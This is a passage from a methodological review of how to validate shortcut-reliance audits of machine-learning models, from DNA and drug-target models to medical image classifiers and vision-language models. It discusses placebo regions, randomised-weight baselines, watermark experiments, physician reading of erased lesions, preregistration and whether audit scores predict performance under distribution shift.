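
$$r_{TS\cdot B} = \frac{r_{TS} - r_{TB}\,r_{SB}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{TB}^2)(1-r_{SB}^2)}}.$$

If prominence alone gave every pair of models a correlation of 0.8, the partial correlation would still be $0.16/0.36 = 0.44$, so a positive value is not enough to show a shortcut. Replacing the tested model with a second baseline trained with another seed would show what value to expect without a shortcut.

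For DNA, researchers can generate the whole input. In *inMOTIFin*, Ferenc, Martini and colleagues (2025) describe software that inserts motifs into random or real sequences, controls which motifs occur together, and records the position of each. They used it to insert two motifs, GATA and TAL, into background sequences, and showed that a simple model built to detect these motifs responded selectively.

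An auditor could use the software to build two models that rely on different motifs. Both would train on sequences where two motifs go with the same label, but one would train with the first motif masked and the other with the second masked. On sequences that contain both motifs, the audit should give opposite results for the two models. The recorded positions cover only the inserted copies, so the auditor also has to search for copies that occur by chance. If all four letters are equally common, a random sequence of 200 letters contains GATA 0.77 times on average on each strand.

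### Cases where the score should be neutral

A placebo region is easy to add to an existing audit. For a kinase, the auditor can shift the pattern of pocket positions along the sequence, treat the shifted region as the pocket, and compare it with the usual scattered controls. The placebo's Reasoning Score should be about 0.5. If it is about 0.41 for DeepConvDTI, the same as for the real pocket, the low score probably comes from the shape of the regions and isn't evidence about the pocket.

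Running the audit on a model with random weights tests whether the result depends on what the model has learned. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (Kang, Anzaku and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2018 study by Adebayo and colleagues in which some attribution methods produced plausible heat maps even for randomly initialised networks. In a perturbation audit, an untrained network can also respond more strongly to one kind of disturbance than another. In a convolutional model, for example, scattered changes reach more windows than adjacent ones whatever the weights are. The average score of several untrained copies is therefore a better baseline than a theoretical value of 0.5.

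The method of Kang and colleagues shows why a theoretical neutral value can mislead. They divide each image into 196 patches, remove one patch at a time and record how much the model's confidence in the correct class falls. Their Maximum Token Spuriosity Index is the largest fall caused by removing a patch outside the object's box, divided by the largest fall caused by removing a patch inside it. They interpret a value above 1 as a sign of a spurious correlation.

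Suppose the box covers 20 patches and the model has no preference for any location. The most influential patch then lies outside the box with probability $176/196$, so the index exceeds 1 for about 90% of such images. If the box covers 176 patches, the index exceeds 1 for only about 10%. Classes with small objects will therefore tend to look more dependent on shortcuts.

Kang and colleagues also define an index based on averages, which removes this effect of box size but becomes unstable when the average inside the box is close to zero. For either index, the auditor could place many random boxes of the same size on the image and check whether the real box gives an unusual value. Comparing models on the same images is safer because the boxes are the same. Kang and colleagues report that the training method had a large effect on reliance even when the architecture stayed the same.

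The chest X-ray audit by Lotfinia and colleagues included two language models that received only the question, not the image. For the opposite-label swap, the team reused these models' original answers, so the score was zero by construction. This zero is a useful reference point in a table, but it cannot reveal a fault in the audit.

In the same-label swap, the language models received exactly the same question again. DeepSeek-R1-7B still changed 0.7% of its answers, which estimates how often answers vary by chance. LLaVA-Med-7B provides a better check because it receives every X-ray through the full software pipeline, so its score of zero is a measured result.

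A neutral case can also expose errors in the software. When Lotfinia and colleagues shortened the question, LLaVA-Med's few recorded answers were all "no", but the software had extracted them from sentences such as "The chest No. is a reference number". An auditor who did not know that this system otherwise always answers "yes" could have mistaken these answers for a change in its diagnosis.

### Whether prominent features distort the scores

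In Clark and colleagues' watermark experiment, visual prominence influenced the heat maps far more than information about the label did. The maps resembled the output of an edge-detection filter, which uses no trained model. The heat-map methods also gave the watermark much less importance when the researchers encoded bright pixels as small numbers instead of large ones.

The models themselves did differ, as their AUROCs on three kinds of test images show:

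| Watermarks in training | Tested with watermarks mostly on dogs | Tested with watermarks equally on both | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly on dogs | 0.923 | 0.790 | 0.863 |
| Equally on cats and dogs | 0.887 | 0.886 | 0.892 |
| None | 0.847 | 0.871 | 0.898 |

This problem is weaker for region perturbations, because removing a watermark that the model ignores leaves the output unchanged, however prominent the watermark is. Prominence can still affect the audit, since blurring a sharp watermark changes more pixels than blurring clear sky. A model may also react to a feature because it is unfamiliar. The models in the last row were trained without watermarks, and their AUROC fell by 0.027 when watermarks appeared equally on cats and dogs and so carried no information about the animal.

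Clark and colleagues compared only attribution methods, but their photographs could also be used to test perturbation audits. Since the researchers added the watermarks to ordinary pictures, an auditor could remove them by restoring the original pixels, which requires no filler and so avoids missingness bias. In models trained with watermarks mostly on dogs, restoring the pixels should make "dog" much less likely for both animals. In models trained with balanced watermarks, the average change should be close to zero. If a perturbation audit could not separate these two groups of models under such good conditions, nobody should trust its results when it uses a black rectangle as filler.

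### Whether the disturbance removed the evidence

Gurram asked two trainee physicians to read 128 images without knowing which ones had been edited. The images were split equally among originals with a lesion, images with the lesion erased, images with a control edit elsewhere, and healthy images. The physicians still reported a finding in 54.7% of their reads of images with erased lesions. Gurram had set a limit of 10% in advance, so the erasures failed the test.

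The limit was too strict, however, because the physicians also reported findings in many healthy images. Adding up the published counts gives:

| Type of image | Reads with a finding, lesion erased | Reads with a finding, healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopy | 3 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| Mixed CT and MRI | 5 of 12 | 6 of 12 |
| Chest X-ray | 9 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| Breast ultrasound | 10 of 14 | 6 of 14 |
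| Brain MRI | 8 of 14 | 2 of 14 |
| All | 35 of 64 | 23 of 64 |

Physicians would probably have reported findings in about 36% of reads even if the erasures had been perfect. The actual rate was 19 percentage points higher, and brain MRI accounts for half of that excess. Gurram concludes that the readings support the erasures only in colonoscopy. The mixed CT and MRI scans also show no excess, but physicians reported findings in half of the healthy scans in that group, so their readings are a weak test. With 12 or 14 reads per cell, none of these comparisons is precise.

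The physicians' readings also affect how to interpret the frontier models' results. The nine models reported a finding 82% of the time on the 13 of 32 erased images where both physicians saw one, and 26% of the time on the 10 where neither did. About six in ten of the models' supposedly false reports on the 32 images came from those 13. Four of the 13 came with a general question about any abnormality, so "yes" could have been correct for a reason unrelated to the erased lesion.

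A model may be able to detect an edit that looks convincing to people. The physicians could barely distinguish edited images from unedited ones, with AUROCs of 0.54 and 0.55. A neural network that Gurram trained to distinguish control edits from originals did so with an AUROC of 0.83. An auditor needs both checks, because physicians can judge whether the lesion is gone and a trained classifier can detect traces of the editing tool.

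Covering a region can also leave evidence in place. The radiologists in the study by Lotfinia and colleagues kept most of their correct answers when the marked box was covered, partly because some boxes were inaccurate. One radiologist changed 62.2% of their correct answers when a box they had judged accurate was covered, compared with 38.4% across all boxes. For the other radiologist, the figures were 24.4% and 13.3%.

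For an altered protein, the equivalent check is to make the protein and measure whether the drug still binds.

### Repeating the audit with an unfamiliar tool

A model that trains on edited images may learn to recognise the editing tool. MedScope-4B lost only part of its advantage with unfamiliar tools, but another of Gurram's systems, which combined several models, did worse. One of its models checked each suspected lesion by erasing it and querying again. This system had the highest clinical utility on the main test, where it erased lesions with the same tool that had produced the test images. With unfamiliar tools, its Evidence Sensitivity Gap (ESG) was no better than the comparison system's, and it reported 6.1 percentage points more of the erased lesions.

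The choice of tool can also matter for models that Gurram did not train. On 125 cases, Gemini 4 Argon still reported 32.8% of the lesions erased with LaMa, a neural inpainting tool, but only 8.8% of those erased with TELEA, an older method that fills the gap smoothly from its edges. Gurram attributes the difference to Gemini detecting the smooth patches. An audit using only TELEA would have made Gemini seem far more reliant on the lesion than one using LaMa.

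Different editing tools also produced different kinds of error in an early version of MedScope-4B. Of the intact lesions the model had found before the edit, it reported 2.7% as absent after LaMa edited another part of the image and 12.9% after TELEA did. With the image generator Stable Diffusion, the model still reported erased lesions 45 times, and 41 of those reports pointed to the erased site. The generator may have drawn something like a lesion there, but the physicians did not read any of these images. If two tools give different results, the auditor has to look at the edited images before deciding which result to trust.

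### Rules fixed in advance

An auditor chooses a region, an operator, a control, a score and a threshold, and each choice gives the auditor another chance to find the expected result. With 27 independent comparisons, each with the usual 5% false positive rate, the probability of at least one false positive is $1 - 0.95^{27}$, or 75%. Gurram preregistered 27 main comparisons and required a p-value below $0.05/27$ for each.

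He also screened 270 rules for turning model outputs into answers. Of the first 128 rules, 19 met his criterion on one half of the validation data, but none of those 19 met it on the other half. None of the remaining 142 met it on the first half. If he had used all the data without splitting it and reported only the best rule, he could easily have presented a chance result as an improvement.

Registering rules in advance is especially useful when the result is unwelcome. Gurram's ring control tests whether an edit near an intact lesion causes a model to classify the lesion as absent. He set three conditions in advance for suspecting such a shortcut. The model's error rate after ring edits had to be at least 10%, at least 5 points higher than after distant edits, and at least 5 points higher than the untrained model's rate. With TELEA, the trained model's error rate was 20.3% after ring edits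 and 12.6% after distant ones, and all three conditions held.

Gurram then made an unplanned comparison among the 112 lesions that both the trained and the untrained model had found. Training increased the extra effect of a nearby edit by only 1.8 points in these lesions. He concludes that training had made the model more sensitive to unfamiliar edits anywhere in the image. This is plausible, and it weakens the warning. But the warning still stands, because the 95% interval runs from −8.0 to 11.6 points and so includes effects larger than his 5-point threshold.

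The choice of control mask also affected the results in Lotfinia and colleagues' audit. Grouping the systems by masks instead of swaps gave the same groups when the control mask lay in a corner, but could not classify Qwen3-VL or MedGemma-1.5 when the control was anatomically matched. A researcher who chose the control after seeing both results could have reported whichever looked better.

### Which tests ISAAC and I-SAFE include

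Tarantino and colleagues used five training runs and two operators in ISAAC. In I-SAFE, Tarantino and colleagues also varied the number of quantiles behind the Quantile-Based Metric. The table gives the contrast between the control and the pocket for each choice:

| Model | 3 quantiles | 5 quantiles | 9 quantiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepConvDTI | −0.011 | −0.038 | −0.031 |
| DeepDTA | −0.021 | −0.033 | −0.028 |
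| TAPB | +0.093 | +0.053 | +0.069 |

The signs do not change, so the choice of quantiles does not explain why TAPB stands out. But these tests only check consistency, and a consistent audit can still be systematically wrong.

Neither paper tries its audit on a model whose reliance is already known, on a placebo region, or on a model with randomised weights. Both cite the 2018 study by Adebayo and colleagues as a reason to distrust heat maps, and that study's weight-randomisation test would be just as useful for their own audits. Without it, readers cannot tell whether DeepConvDTI's Reasoning Score of 0.414 is unusually low for its architecture or is what an untrained copy would get under scattered controls.

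The tests with randomised weights and placebo regions should come first, because neither requires any training. Testing a model with a planted tag would take longer, but only that test can show whether the audit detects a shortcut.

### Whether the scores predict performance on shifted data

Most users want to know whether a model will keep working when the shortcut stops working. An audit score is useful for this if it predicts how much accuracy the model loses on data where the relation between the shortcut and the label has changed. It should also predict this loss better than ordinary accuracy does.

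The figures from Clark and colleagues suggest what such a score has to measure. Assume that a model's scores for cats and dogs follow bell curves of equal width whose averages are $d$ standard deviations apart, and that a watermark moves every score towards "dog" by $\delta$ standard deviations. If a share $p$ of the dogs and a share $q$ of the cats have watermarks, then

$$\text{AUROC} = \bigl[pq + (1-p)(1-q)\bigr]\,\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{d}{\sqrt2}\right) + p(1-q)\,\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{d+\delta}{\sqrt2}\right) + q(1-p)\,\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{d-\delta}{\sqrt2}\right),$$

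where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the models trained with watermarks mostly on dogs, the AUROC of 0.863 without watermarks gives $d = 1.55$. The AUROC of 0.790 with balanced watermarks then gives $\delta = 1.75$, so the watermark moves the score further than the difference between an average cat and an average dog.

From these two values, the formula predicts an AUROC of 0.928 on images with the training pattern, and Clark and colleagues measured 0.923. For the reverse pattern, with watermarks on 20% of dogs and 80% of cats, it predicts about 0.60.

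An auditor needs no shifted data to measure $\delta$ and could do it by removing the watermarks and recording the average response. The prediction depends on the size of the response relative to the distance between the classes. The Reasoning Score discards the size of the response, so an auditor could not use it to make this prediction even if it ranked the models correctly. The formula also requires the auditor to know which feature will shift and by how much.

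Results on real shifts are less encouraging. On Gurram's main test, MedScope-4B had a much higher ESG than Gemini 4 Argon, while Gemini was slightly more accurate on images with a lesion. He then tested both on four new datasets. The table gives their accuracy on images with a lesion:

| New dataset | MedScope-4B | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Breast ultrasound | 73% | 71% |
| Brain tumours (MRI) | 53% | 62% |
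| Polyps (colonoscopy) | 69% | 97% |
| Pneumothorax (chest X-ray) | 0% | 66% |

Gemini did better on three of the four, so accuracy on the main test predicted the order better than ESG did. This is only one pair of models, and the comparison is a demanding test of ESG, which mainly measures whether a model stops reporting a lesion once the lesion is gone. Even so, a high ESG should not reassure a hospital that a model will find lesions in its own patients.

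Lotfinia and colleagues' eight systems stayed in their groups on CheXpert, but their ranking by balanced accuracy held up just as well. Its rank correlation between the two collections of X-rays was 0.976, so an audit score could add almost nothing to what accuracy already predicted. Images from another hospital are therefore not always a hard test, because the same shortcuts may work there too.

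A proper study would train perhaps 20 models with shortcuts of different strengths, audit them on ordinary data, and then measure how much accuracy each one loses when the shortcut is reversed. The number of models matters because a meaningless score would rank three models correctly by chance one time in six, but five models only one time in 120.

For the drug-target models, the shifted data could be kinase families left out of training. If the audit results reflect real reliance on the pocket, TAPB should lose less accuracy on these kinases than DeepDTA and DeepConvDTI. Since TAPB's training method also aims to reduce memorisation, the study should include versions of TAPB with and without that method. The researchers should record the predicted order before training any models.
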